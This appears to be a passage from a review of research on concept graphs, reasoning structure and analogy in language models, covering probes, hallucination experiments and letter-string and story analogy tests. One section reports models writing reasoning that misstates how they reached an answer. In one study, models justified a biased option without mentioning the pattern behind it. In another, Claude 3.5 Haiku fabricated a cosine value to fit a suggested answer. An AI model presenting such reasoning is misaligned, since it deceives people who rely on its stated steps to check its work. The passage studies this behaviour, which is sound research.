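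Even if CoNet is right about practice on mathematics, we can infer little from it about the carmaker and the clinic. Their stories continue in different words, so under the stricter definition they would hardly ever share a node, no matter how similar their relations are.

### Graphs recovered from reasoning

Three other groups built graphs from the reasoning that models had produced or were about to produce. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, used activations from models as they wrote. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, used only the written text. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, started from known solutions and looked for their structure in the activations. A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, one whose arrows never lead back to where they started. All these studies use the word "graph", but they disagree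 about what a node is:

| Study | Node | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, knowledge graphs | A thing, such as a country | A named relation |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | A cluster of activations, each averaged over a solution so far | The next steps of a worked solution |
| Cai and colleagues | A run of tokens that the model predicts with near certainty | The probability that one run follows another |
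| Hu and colleagues | All unfinished texts that the model would continue in nearly the same way | The probability of moving from one such state to another |
| Minegishi and colleagues | One of 200 clusters of activations, each averaged over a line of text | The order in which the model visited the clusters |
| Xiong and colleagues | A passage that another language model judged to be one step | "Supports" or "contradicts", as that other model judged |
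| Zhong and colleagues | A premise, an intermediate conclusion or the answer | The use of one statement to derive another |

Only the first of these is a concept graph in the ordinary sense. The last has whole statements as nodes, which were necessary to represent the carmaker's story, but an edge in it means only that one statement depends on another.

Minegishi and colleagues compared a model trained for long reasoning with the base model it came from. The reasoning model's graphs were wider and returned to earlier nodes much more often, about five times per problem. Some nodes had clear meanings, such as addition, multiplication, or lines that begin with "Wait". But a return to the addition node means only that the model did another addition, not that it came back to an earlier thought. Reasoning models also write more, which gives them more opportunities to return to a node. And the clustering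 method, when set to 200 groups, will divide any set of activations into 200 groups, whether or not the model has 200 distinct states.

Xiong and colleagues found that models answered difficult science questions more accurately when their written steps branched and converged more, with correlations of about 0.67. When long worked examples were added to the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.1%, and the share of its steps that branched fell from 84% to 28%. The added examples may have affected accuracy and branching separately, so we can't tell whether branching helped. The graph of these steps describes only what the models wrote, not what happened inside them.

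Zhong and colleagues come closest to testing for a graph inside a model. Their main problems give a set of facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows. They gave a model the facts and rules, followed by one statement from the proof, and recorded its activations for that statement. They then trained linear read-outs, called probes, to estimate how far along the proof each statement was, how many steps separated two statements, and whether one led directly to the other. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and much better than probes given the statement without the facts and rules. When models wrote out their own reasoning, the correct graph became easier to read in attempts that reached the right answer, but hardly any easier in those that failed.

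A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. Partway through an answer, they shifted the activations of a model with 4 billion weights toward a pattern that the probes would decode as the correct graph. This raised the number of correct answers from 47 to 73 on the 363 problems that the model had originally got wrong, and made almost no difference on those it had got right. These activations therefore affect the reasoning, at least sometimes. But the researchers calculated the shift from the correct proof, so it may have given the model some of the solution as well as a better-organised graph.

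### Wrong turns and missing steps

If reasoning follows paths, some errors should look like wrong paths. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain hallucinations this way in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* Hallucinations are fluent statements that the prompt or the facts don't support, and the paper describes two ways they arise.

In path reuse, a model follows a connection stored in its weights when the prompt calls for a different one. Dai and colleagues trained small models on a graph of ten nodes. Each prompt listed some of the graph's edges and asked for a path that used only those. Early in training, the models often gave paths that existed in the full graph but used edges missing from the prompt. Models trained on plenty of examples learned to use only the listed edges, but those trained on just 0.1% of the possible examples kept making the error.

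In path compression, a model skips a step. Other small models had to memorise paths through graphs of 1,000 nodes. They became almost perfect, then got worse with more training on the same paths. In one graph, accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. In another, the most common error was to name a node three hops ahead, and models tended to skip nodes with few connections in favour of nodes with many. Dai and colleagues also had a language model turn paths between invented people into short stories. Models trained on these stories also left people out of the chain, and they produced their most complete chains early in training.

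The proposed cause of path compression is association. Nodes on the same path often appear in the same text, so the model learns that they belong together but loses the order in which they come. The direct link from Dallas to Austin may be a compressed path that happens to give the right answer. If the question were which state Dallas is in, the same shortcut would produce an error. These experiments suggest that even a model trained only on paths can learn an imprecise version of the graph. However, they used small models and artificial data, and nobody has shown how many of a chatbot's false statements arise this way.

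### A flow instead of a walk

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Reasoning* that reasoning is a smooth flow through the space of activations, and that logic controls its speed and direction. They reject the graph picture altogether because they think it suggests random jumps between separate nodes, which predicts the process poorly. Activations may look that noisy if we take each step in isolation, but they follow a much more orderly course when the model reads each step together with everything before it.

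To measure this course, Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations over each step of an argument, which gives one point per step. The velocity is the arrow from one point to the next. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points. For example, if an argument about weather passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and one about sport passes through (5, 5), (6, 5) and (6, 6), their positions are far apart, but their velocities are the same, (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and both paths have a curvature of about 1.4.

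They had GPT-5 write arguments with 30 different logical structures on 20 topics in four languages, then gave them to several open models to read. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, had these average similarities, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Arguments that share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
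| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Curvature depends mostly on the logic of the argument, unlike position, which depends mostly on the language. When the researchers shuffled the steps, the similarity in curvature between arguments with the same logic fell to 0.02.

This result doesn't rule out a graph. The main experiments compare the arguments with shuffled ones, not with the predictions of a random walk. Smoothness is an assumption, since the data are separate points and we can draw a smooth curve through any list of points. A walk on a graph can also have a direction, as in CoNet, where the trained edges mostly lead one way. The similarity may not come from logic, because arguments built on the same template probably have an "if" sentence or a "therefore" sentence in the same place, and shuffling would destroy that match too.

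The models were also reading arguments written by another model, so the experiment tests how they process reasoning, not how they produce it. If the result does reflect logic, it could support claim 2 as easily as it undermines claim 3, because a logical step that moves the activations in a similar direction across topics is much like a relation that the model can reuse.

### Do the steps show how the model got its answer?

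Even a perfect graph of a chain of thought may not describe the computation that produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

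In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. In one experiment, they inserted a mistake into the steps and checked whether the final answer changed. On some tasks it often did, so the model was relying on what it had written. On others the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that the steps had little effect on it. Newer models train far more heavily on long reasoning, so the proportions may have changed.

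In the artificial worlds of Prystawski and colleagues, only relevant variables helped. But extra tokens can also help without stating any steps, as irrelevant numbers did in Greenblatt's tests. An improvement from longer text is therefore not enough to show that the model followed the path it wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its internal computation. The two matched for a problem that involved the square root of 0.64. The researchers also asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and that the answer was 4. The cosine is really about 0.76, which gives 3. The model had found the 0.8 by working backward from the suggested answer to a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5.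 Its written path from the cosine to the answer therefore reversed the order of its computation.

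## Can models carry a pattern from one situation to another?

Someone who uses the carmaker's story to advise the clinic is making an analogy, with the carmaker's case as the source and the clinic's as the target. The easiest way to test whether a language model can do this is to put both situations in the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. These tests measure the model's answers, not how it produces them.

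### Matching relations before details

Gentner's theory of analogy, structure-mapping, treats knowledge as a network of concepts and statements about them. A statement about one thing, such as YELLOW (sun), gives an attribute. A statement that connects two or more things, such as REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun), gives a relation. To make sense of "the atom is like the solar system", a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet, then carries statements across by three rules:

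1. Drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
2. Try to keep the relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones.

Gentner calls the third rule the systematicity principle. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter. These two relations have the same form, but people carry over only the first, because the difference in temperature isn't part of the system that connects mass, attraction, distance and revolution. Those four all depend on each other. For example, if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

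In the carmaker's story, the revelation causes the distrust, so the two carry over to the clinic together. The carmaker may also be older than the journalist's newspaper, but that doesn't affect the story.

The rules depend only on the form of the statements. Suppose someone explains that heat in a house is like water in a vessel. They know that a lid sits on top of a vessel, and that puncturing a full vessel causes the water to flow out. The rules select the second fact because CAUSE connects several statements, and this fact suggests that heat will escape through a hole in the wall. Gentner needs no special rule in favor of causes. The inference is only a candidate, so the person still has to check whether it is true of houses.

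According to Gentner (2025), researchers now generally agree with the theory that people make analogies by lining up similar relations and pairing things by their roles. The theory is about people, though, and a model that gives the same answers may reach them differently. If two situations share their details as well as their relations, a model can match them by the details alone, so a good test needs situations that share only the relations.

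Those are also the hardest cases to think of because, as Gentner pointed out, only shared relations can remind us of a distant situation, while any shared detail can remind us of a similar one. Once found, though, a distant case is often more useful because it has fewer irrelevant matches to distract us from the principle.

### Finding a useful case and using it

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

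Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all of them mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* reports that about 10% of people solved the tumour problem unaided, 30% solved it after reading the story, and 75–92% solved it when they were also given a hint to use the story. The hint didn't explain that the army corresponds to the rays, so most people could evidently work that out for themselves but had failed to notice that the story was relevant.

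Psychologists call these two steps retrieval (finding a useful past case in memory) and mapping (matching it to the new one). A common way to study retrieval is to compare people who get a hint with people who don't (Novick and Holyoak, 1991). In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people who had memorised the fortress story along with two unrelated stories could still use it if they got the hint. Far fewer used it without the hint, even when it was the only story they had read.

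The mapping is also imperfect. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue. The two cases match only under a more general description, such as "the full force can't all go by one route". Capturing a fortress and destroying a tumour are also slightly different relations. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people connect the two through a shared meaning, "overcoming". Gentner assumed instead that matched relations are identical, since otherwise the theory would also have to explain what makes two relations similar. A concept graph has the same difficulty. If "capture" and "destroy" are different edge labels, the lesson can't pass from one to the other without a more general relation that covers both.

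*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on the tumour problem. Given only the problem, the model proposed injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. When the fortress story came first, it proposed converging rays, and when asked, it matched the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. When two unrelated stories were added to the prompt, it proposed the injection again. When told to consider the earlier stories, it identified the relevant one and again proposed converging rays.

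This resembles the human results, but it comes from a few conversations, so there are no solution rates to compare. Psychology textbooks have also printed the fortress story and the tumour problem together for decades, so GPT-3's training data may well have included the pair. If it did, it is odd that GPT-3 still needed the story.

Webb and colleagues also used a problem from a study of children, in which the solver must move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl with objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. The source of the analogy was a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles. GPT-3 could name the main correspondences between the story and the problem, but its solutions were elaborate and made no mechanical sense. A correct mapping is of little use to a solver who doesn't understand how tubes work, and an adviser to the clinic likewise has to know something about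 clinics.

In these tests, retrieval meant finding the right story in a short prompt. GPT-3 had no memory of particular episodes, so without the fortress story in the prompt, it went back to its old answer. A story seen in training can change the model's weights, but these tests don't show whether that helps with later problems.

Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, argued that models could solve the analogies people gave them, but that no AI had yet noticed on its own that a distant case could illuminate a new problem in a way that advances knowledge. This was an opinion about the models of early 2025, and he did not test it with an experiment. A test would need something like Gick and Holyoak's condition without the hint, using a source case that the model had encountered long before and that was not in the prompt.

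### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

The longest debate about analogy in language models is about letter-string puzzles. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised them to study analogy using problems that require almost no knowledge of the world. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. In harder versions, the letters come in pairs, run backward, or have other letters mixed in.

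Webb and colleagues gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student, and it tended to have trouble with the same kinds of puzzle as the students did, with a correlation of 0.7. It also did well when the rule had to carry over from letters to words, as in a b c → a b d, cold cool warm → ?. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training on such tasks.

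But the alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in text. A model could know that m comes after l without having a "next in order" relation that it could apply to anything else. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had proposed testing for this kind of narrow knowledge by changing a task's conventions so that the same procedure gives different answers. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before. On most of these "counterfactual" tasks, GPT-4 and other models beat chance but did worse than on the ordinary ones, so their ability seemed to depend partly on the usual conventions.

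For letter strings, the obvious change is to scramble the alphabet and print the new order in the prompt:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Scrambled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order | abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz | xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse |
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | b f z t → b f z n |
| Puzzle | i j k l → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | p d i s |

The rule is the same in both columns. In the scrambled order, n follows t and s follows c. A solver who mistakenly went back to the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

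In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) gave GPT-3 and 121 students puzzles in this scrambled alphabet. The students did about as well as on ordinary puzzles, while GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds. The two exceptions were deleting a repeated letter and putting letters in order, neither of which requires the solver to supply a new letter. However, Hodel and West also changed the step from one letter to two, so the alphabet was not the only difference from the original puzzles.

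Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled alphabet adds a second task. They argued that a model has to convert each letter to its position in that alphabet, so that b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, q a h v changed to q a h m, and the model had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote code to look up the positions, found that the last letter had moved two places, and correctly answered k w b t.

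With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one letter and 30 of 60 with a step of two, which was close to the human level. Without code it did much worse. A new scrambled alphabet made almost no difference, so the model probably hadn't memorised the answers. The failures fit the counting explanation too. With a step of two, GPT-4 failed nine of the ten puzzles about extending a sequence, and it used code to find the size of the step only in the one it solved.

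Webb and colleagues also told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written steps and not from better counting.

They also looked at the wrong answers. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the scrambled order, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters explains the example equally well, and gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid rule of this kind, a similar share to that among human errors. A low score can therefore be partly due to reasonable answers being marked wrong.

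Webb and colleagues were answering both Hodel and West's study and an early one by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter of an altered alphabet, only that s comes next. In their tests, GPT-4 could name the next letter almost without fail in every altered alphabet, but on the simplest puzzles it averaged 45% across all the alphabets, compared with 75% for people. At least for steps of one letter, GPT-4 seemed to have learned the relation but often failed to apply it in analogies.

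A second test used grids of digits that Webb and colleagues had invented. The digits in each grid followed a rule, as in 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The blank was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it somewhere else, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, and a weakness in counting doesn't obviously explain the drop. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either the model or the people, so GPT-4's skill at these grids depended on a familiar layout but not on familiar digits.

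Neither test let the models write out their reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell left that for later work, and agreed with Webb and colleagues that a plain prompt was the fairest test of analogy.

### Recent models on the same puzzles

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on the scrambled-alphabet puzzles. Each model answered 1,200 puzzles, 100 for each combination of six kinds of puzzle and two step sizes. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

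| Model | Step of one letter | Step of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models did better than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment, who had averaged 51.5% on two-letter steps. This suggests that GPT-3 and GPT-4 weren't held back by a limit on language models in general.

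GPT-5.4 did worse when it reasoned less, scoring 89.3% on one-letter steps at low effort, about ten points below its score at high effort. But we can't tell from the scores how it reasoned. A model could number the letters and do arithmetic, as GPT-4's code did, which is closer to running a program than to following relations between concepts. It could also look up the next letter in the prompt, one letter at a time. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, so the results can't settle the argument about counting. The puzzles have also been public since 2024, and all of them used a single scrambled alphabet.

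Some of the low scores may be misleading because exact matching counts an answer as wrong even when it follows a valid alternative rule. One kind of puzzle asks the solver to repair a sequence by replacing the letter that is out of place. With two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. In the earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code failed all ten puzzles of this kind, but every one of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. A score of 3% might therefore mean that a model couldn't see the pattern or that it consistently saw a different one.

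Even a model with a perfect score would have shown only a small part of what the carmaker's story requires. The prompt gives the order of the letters. Nearly every puzzle depends on one relation, "comes next", and the letter strings involve no cause and effect.

### Stories with the same causes

Gentner and colleagues wrote a set of stories that do depend on causes, and Webb and colleagues used them to test models. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears and suspects that they are rotten. Julius wants to get some to find out, can't reach them, and is disappointed. The solver has to choose which of two stories about a girl called Cindy is the better analogy:

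- Cindy thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out. She can't afford them and is disappointed.
- Cindy wants some records but can't afford them. She gets over it, and decides that they are probably boring anyway.

Both stories have the same girl, the same records and much the same events. But in the second, the low opinion of the records comes after the disappointment and seems to result from it, so only the first has the same causal structure as the original. This is a nearly direct test of Gentner's systematicity principle, because the solver has to attend to how the events are connected.

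GPT-3 did clearly worse than students on these stories, and when the characters and setting differed from the original, as they do here, it wasn't reliably better than chance. GPT-4 did much better. In Lewis and Mitchell's test, it chose correctly in 31 of 36 trials (86%), compared with 78% for people. But unlike people, GPT-4 was affected by the order of the stories. It was right in all 18 trials when the correct story came first, and in only 13 of 18 when it came second.

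Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often followed the original almost sentence by sentence, which gave solvers a clue unrelated to causes. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%, so both had apparently been getting some help from the wording. There were only 18 stories, too few to tell whether GPT-4 had really lost more than people.

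A larger test, with 24,000 pairs of stories, was harder for the models of the time. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, reports that ChatGPT picked the best analogy at most 44.2% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people and 25% for guessing. ChatGPT did worse when given one or three worked examples. These results come from an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models do far better on a similar task.

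McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested models with short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. In one, someone remembers the struggle of starting a business and says that gold has to go through the hottest furnace. Another story for the same proverb is about a young presenter who grows stronger with each obstacle. Given one story, a model had to rank others so that those with the same proverb came first. Some of the wrong stories resembled the given story on the surface but had a different message.

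The researchers scored each ranking by its average precision. Suppose two stories in the list are correct and the model ranks them first and fourth. The precision at first place is 1, because the only story so far is correct. At fourth place it is 0.5, because two of the four stories so far are correct. The score is the average of the two, 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

For the Llama 3 models, they compared two methods. They asked the model to rate each candidate, and they trained a probe to rank the candidates from the model's activations. The probe was a small read-out like those in the studies of reasoning graphs. They could only prompt GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose activations aren't public. A second task was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as lines in which satiety might thirst and strength might be weakened.

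| Method | Stories | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, prompt | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The distance between phrases explains the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 more simply than McGovern and colleagues' conclusion that Llama encodes parallel phrasing but can't use it when prompted. Parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, better than the probe. Adding the activations to the distance improved that score by only 0.0002. The activations came from a model that had processed the whole sermon, so they may have contained the rough position of each phrase. In the prompts, the researchers shuffled the candidates to remove this clue. The probe's success is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes information about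 rhetoric that is missing from its answers.

On the stories, the Llama models did poorly under both methods. Across all pairs of a correct and a wrong story, the prompted Llama models rated the correct one higher slightly less than half the time, about as often as random ratings would. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 89% of pairs.

That is a large improvement, and these stories were harder to match by their details than the ones about Cindy. But the improvement may not involve structure-mapping. A model could work out the moral of each story separately and then compare them. A reader can see that hardship makes both the business owner and Lily stronger without pairing the characters in one story with those in the other. For the clinic, a moral such as "dishonesty comes out in the end" would be useful advice, but a model couldn't tell from it that the patients are the people who will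 stop trusting the clinic, or that a nurse could play the journalist's part.

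## What happens inside a model when it makes an analogy?

Test scores can't show how a model makes an analogy, so researchers have looked for the mechanism inside open models and tiny models they trained themselves. They have found several mechanisms that could produce an analogy. A model can form similar representations of things that play similar roles, apply the relation between one pair of words to another pair, and use variables as a computer program does. If one concept graph produced all of these, many of the same internal parts should be active whatever the analogy is about.

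### Two sets of things with the same relations

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built a task much like Hinton's two family trees. It had two sets of ten invented things. Within the first set, every thing had a labeled relation to every other thing. The researchers copied the labels to the second set, so that each thing had a counterpart there with the same relations. They trained models on three kinds of fact:

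- A single relation, such as "1, r, 2".
- A two-hop chain, which starts from one thing, lists two relations, and ends with the thing they lead to.
- A correspondence, such as "1, f, 11", where f is a special token that means "the counterpart of".

They held out a tenth of the chains and a tenth of the correspondences for testing. To complete an unseen correspondence, a model had to find the item in the second set with the matching relations, whereas Hinton's network never had to name a counterpart.

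The basic model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to complete unseen chains, and later unseen correspondences. Holding out a tenth of ten correspondences leaves only one to test, but the ability also appeared with 50 things in each set.

To find out what had changed, Minegishi and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, as Park and colleagues had for their grid of words, but measured the distances between counterparts rather than neighbours:

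E = sum over all pairs of counterparts of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the list of numbers that the model stores for thing i. Suppose the lists have two numbers each, with the carmaker at (0, 0), its buyers at (0, 2), the clinic at (1, 0) and its patients at (1, 2). The carmaker and the clinic are counterparts, and the squared distance between them is 1. The same is true of the buyers and the patients, so the energy is 2. If the clinic and the patients changed places, each squared distance would be 1² + 2² = 5, and the energy would be 10. In the trained models, the energy fell substantially before accuracy on unseen correspondences improved.

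Once the two sets line up like this, making the analogy is easy. To get from the carmaker to the clinic, we add (1, 0). If the model stores (1, 0) for the token f, then adding it to the buyers gives (1, 2), the position of the patients, even if no training fact ever paired the two. In general,

e_t ≈ e_s + f,

where e_s is the source and e_t is its counterpart. The attention head brings information about the source to the position of f, and the model adds the two together. Minegishi and colleagues found signs of both steps. Attention from f to the source tended to grow before accuracy improved, and as accuracy rose, the arrow from source to target came to point in the same direction as f.

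This is the arithmetic of king − man + woman. It can't handle a relation like "opposite of", which runs in both directions, but f only maps the first set to the second.

The direction of f is better evidence for this mechanism than the energy. If all four points were in the same place, the energy would be zero and the model couldn't distinguish the clinic from its patients. If the clinic were at (10, 0) and its patients at (10, 2), the energy would be 200, but adding (10, 0) would still give the right answer every time.

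### When the analogy fails

The models learned to make analogies much less reliably than they learned to chain facts. They never learned to make analogies when the researchers withheld 90% of the correspondences, or when they used very strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and is meant to discourage memorisation. Moderate weight decay made analogies appear sooner, and even the strongest setting didn't stop the models from chaining facts. Removing many of the relations within each set also prevented analogies, and accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the copied labels with random ones.

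In the most revealing failure, the models could not make analogies when the number of different relations was cut from 10,000 to 100. A set of ten things has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 relations, hardly any occurs twice within a set, so each one almost uniquely identifies a pair and its counterpart. With 100, many recur within a set. Real-world relations such as "causes" and "part of" each connect an enormous number of things, and we tell those things apart by how their relations combine. The experiment therefore shows that a model can line up two sets using many rare relations, but a model reasoning with a concept graph would have to do it using a few common ones. With 1,000 relations, some models learned to make analogies and then lost the ability as training continued, while the energy rose again.

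Larger models did not reliably do better. Models that stored 64 numbers per token almost never learned analogies. Those with 128 or 256 were more likely to, but those with 512 had more difficulty. Adding layers could also hurt. Minegishi and colleagues caution that this may be an artefact of training every model with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. When they tried other rates, the deeper models did well.

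They also looked for the mechanism in Gemma 2, an open language model, by putting two miniature sets in the prompt. A simplified version of the prompt is "1a2, 1b3. 6a4, 6b7. 1~6, 3~", which should continue with 7. Relation b leads from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 7, so if 1 corresponds to 6, then 3 corresponds to 7. The model with 2 billion weights gave 7 a probability of 74%. In both this model and a larger version, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers, while the probability of the right answer rose. This seemed to happen within a single forward pass, whereas the small models had needed a long period of training. Llama models showed a similar pattern, as did Gemma on a set of analogies in ordinary language.

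The 74% probability of 7 was for a prompt with a marker around each number. When the researchers removed the markers, leaving the text exactly as it appears above, the probability fell to 9%. The energy results are only correlations. The energy would also fall if all the activations moved closer together, not just those of counterparts, although plots of the activations show the two sets lining up. The researchers say the mechanism still needs stronger tests by intervention.

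### Properties that spread by resemblance

Analogies in real life rarely come with a token that means "the counterpart of". Minegishi and colleagues tried a version of the task without one, and some ability to make analogies still appeared, but with lower accuracy. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a simpler kind of analogy that needs no such token, in which the model infers that two things that share one property also share another. For example, a model learns that chairs and sofas are used for resting and that a sofa is furniture. The test is whether it concludes that a chair is furniture.

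Training a model to give the same answer for "chair" and "sofa" can make its internal representations of the two words more similar. If the representations become nearly identical, the weights that lead from "sofa" to "furniture" will also lead from "chair" to "furniture". Hinton's network used the same weights for Colin and Alfonso because their representations were similar too.

Xu and colleagues proved that the order of training matters in a very simple model, with one attention layer and one further layer. The model infers that a chair is furniture if it learns all the facts together, or if it learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting before it learns that a sofa is furniture. If it learns last that sofas are used for resting, it gets all the training facts right but does no better than chance on whether a chair is furniture. Its representations of chairs and sofas point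 in almost the same direction when the inference succeeds and are almost at right angles when it fails.

This happens because a model that already represents chairs and sofas separately can learn the last fact without making those representations more similar. It can just adjust its final layer so that "sofa" also leads to "resting". The proof assumes something close to this, because it freezes the attention layer before the last set of facts. But GPT-2 gave the same result with nothing frozen, making the inference 100% of the time in both good orders and 0.7% of the time in the bad one.

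The researchers then trained three pretrained language models on facts about real objects, with these success rates:

| Model | All facts together | Resemblance first | Resemblance last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

These models had probably learned that a chair is furniture before the experiment, which may be why they gave many right answers even with the worst order. Earlier learning can't easily explain the differences between the columns, though, since each model started with the same training in all three.

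Xu and colleagues also applied the theory to two-hop questions. Suppose a model learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C. Their simple model can't get from A to C, because B as an answer and B as a starting point have separate representations. It can if the training data also contains facts of the form "B is B", which they call identity bridges. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of such questions correctly with the bridges and none without them. If Dallas and Texas worked this way, a model would answer "Austin" without stepping from one node to the next, because its representation of Dallas would have come to resemble that of Texas and so inherited the state's capital.

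Reasoning by resemblance is crude because, unlike Gentner's rules, resemblance doesn't determine which properties should carry over. If a model represented the clinic and the carmaker alike because both had hidden something, it might infer that the clinic would lose trust, as the carmaker did, but it might also wrongly infer that the clinic has a factory. Xu and colleagues measured only whether a property transferred, not whether the conclusion was true.

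### Knowing a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied how ordinary language models complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They first removed relations that have several possible answers or change over time, such as "head of state". They then removed analogies that a model could get right or wrong for reasons unrelated to analogy. A model might lack the fact that Orwell wrote *1984*, so the researchers asked it for both authors directly and dropped the analogy if it got either wrong. It might also output "George Orwell" whenever *1984* appears, so they dropped the analogy if it gave the right answer to "*1984* is to" alone or to a version with Jane Austen left out. For each of three models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, they took 500 of the remaining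 analogies that the model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

To find out where the important information was, Lee and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier words. Blocking *Persuasion* had little effect. Blocking Jane Austen or *1984* in the middle and upper layers hurt the model's answers much more, so the information needed from the first pair seems to collect at Jane Austen's name. They then copied activations into other prompts and had the model describe them, much as Liu and colleagues did with multi-hop questions. Facts about the individual people and books were readable whether or not the model went on to answer correctly, but the relation, "author of", was readable much less often before wrong answers.

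A missing relation would explain many of the errors, but supplying the relation often didn't fix them. For three relations (author, composer and official language), the researchers replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from an analogy the model had completed correctly. This corrected about a third of the errors, which suggests that getting the relation out of the first pair wasn't the only problem. For the remaining errors, the researchers copied the activation at the second name, such as Jane Austen, into the position of the word "as".

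| Errors corrected | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| By copying, out of the rest | 38.1% | 25.9% | 30.5% |
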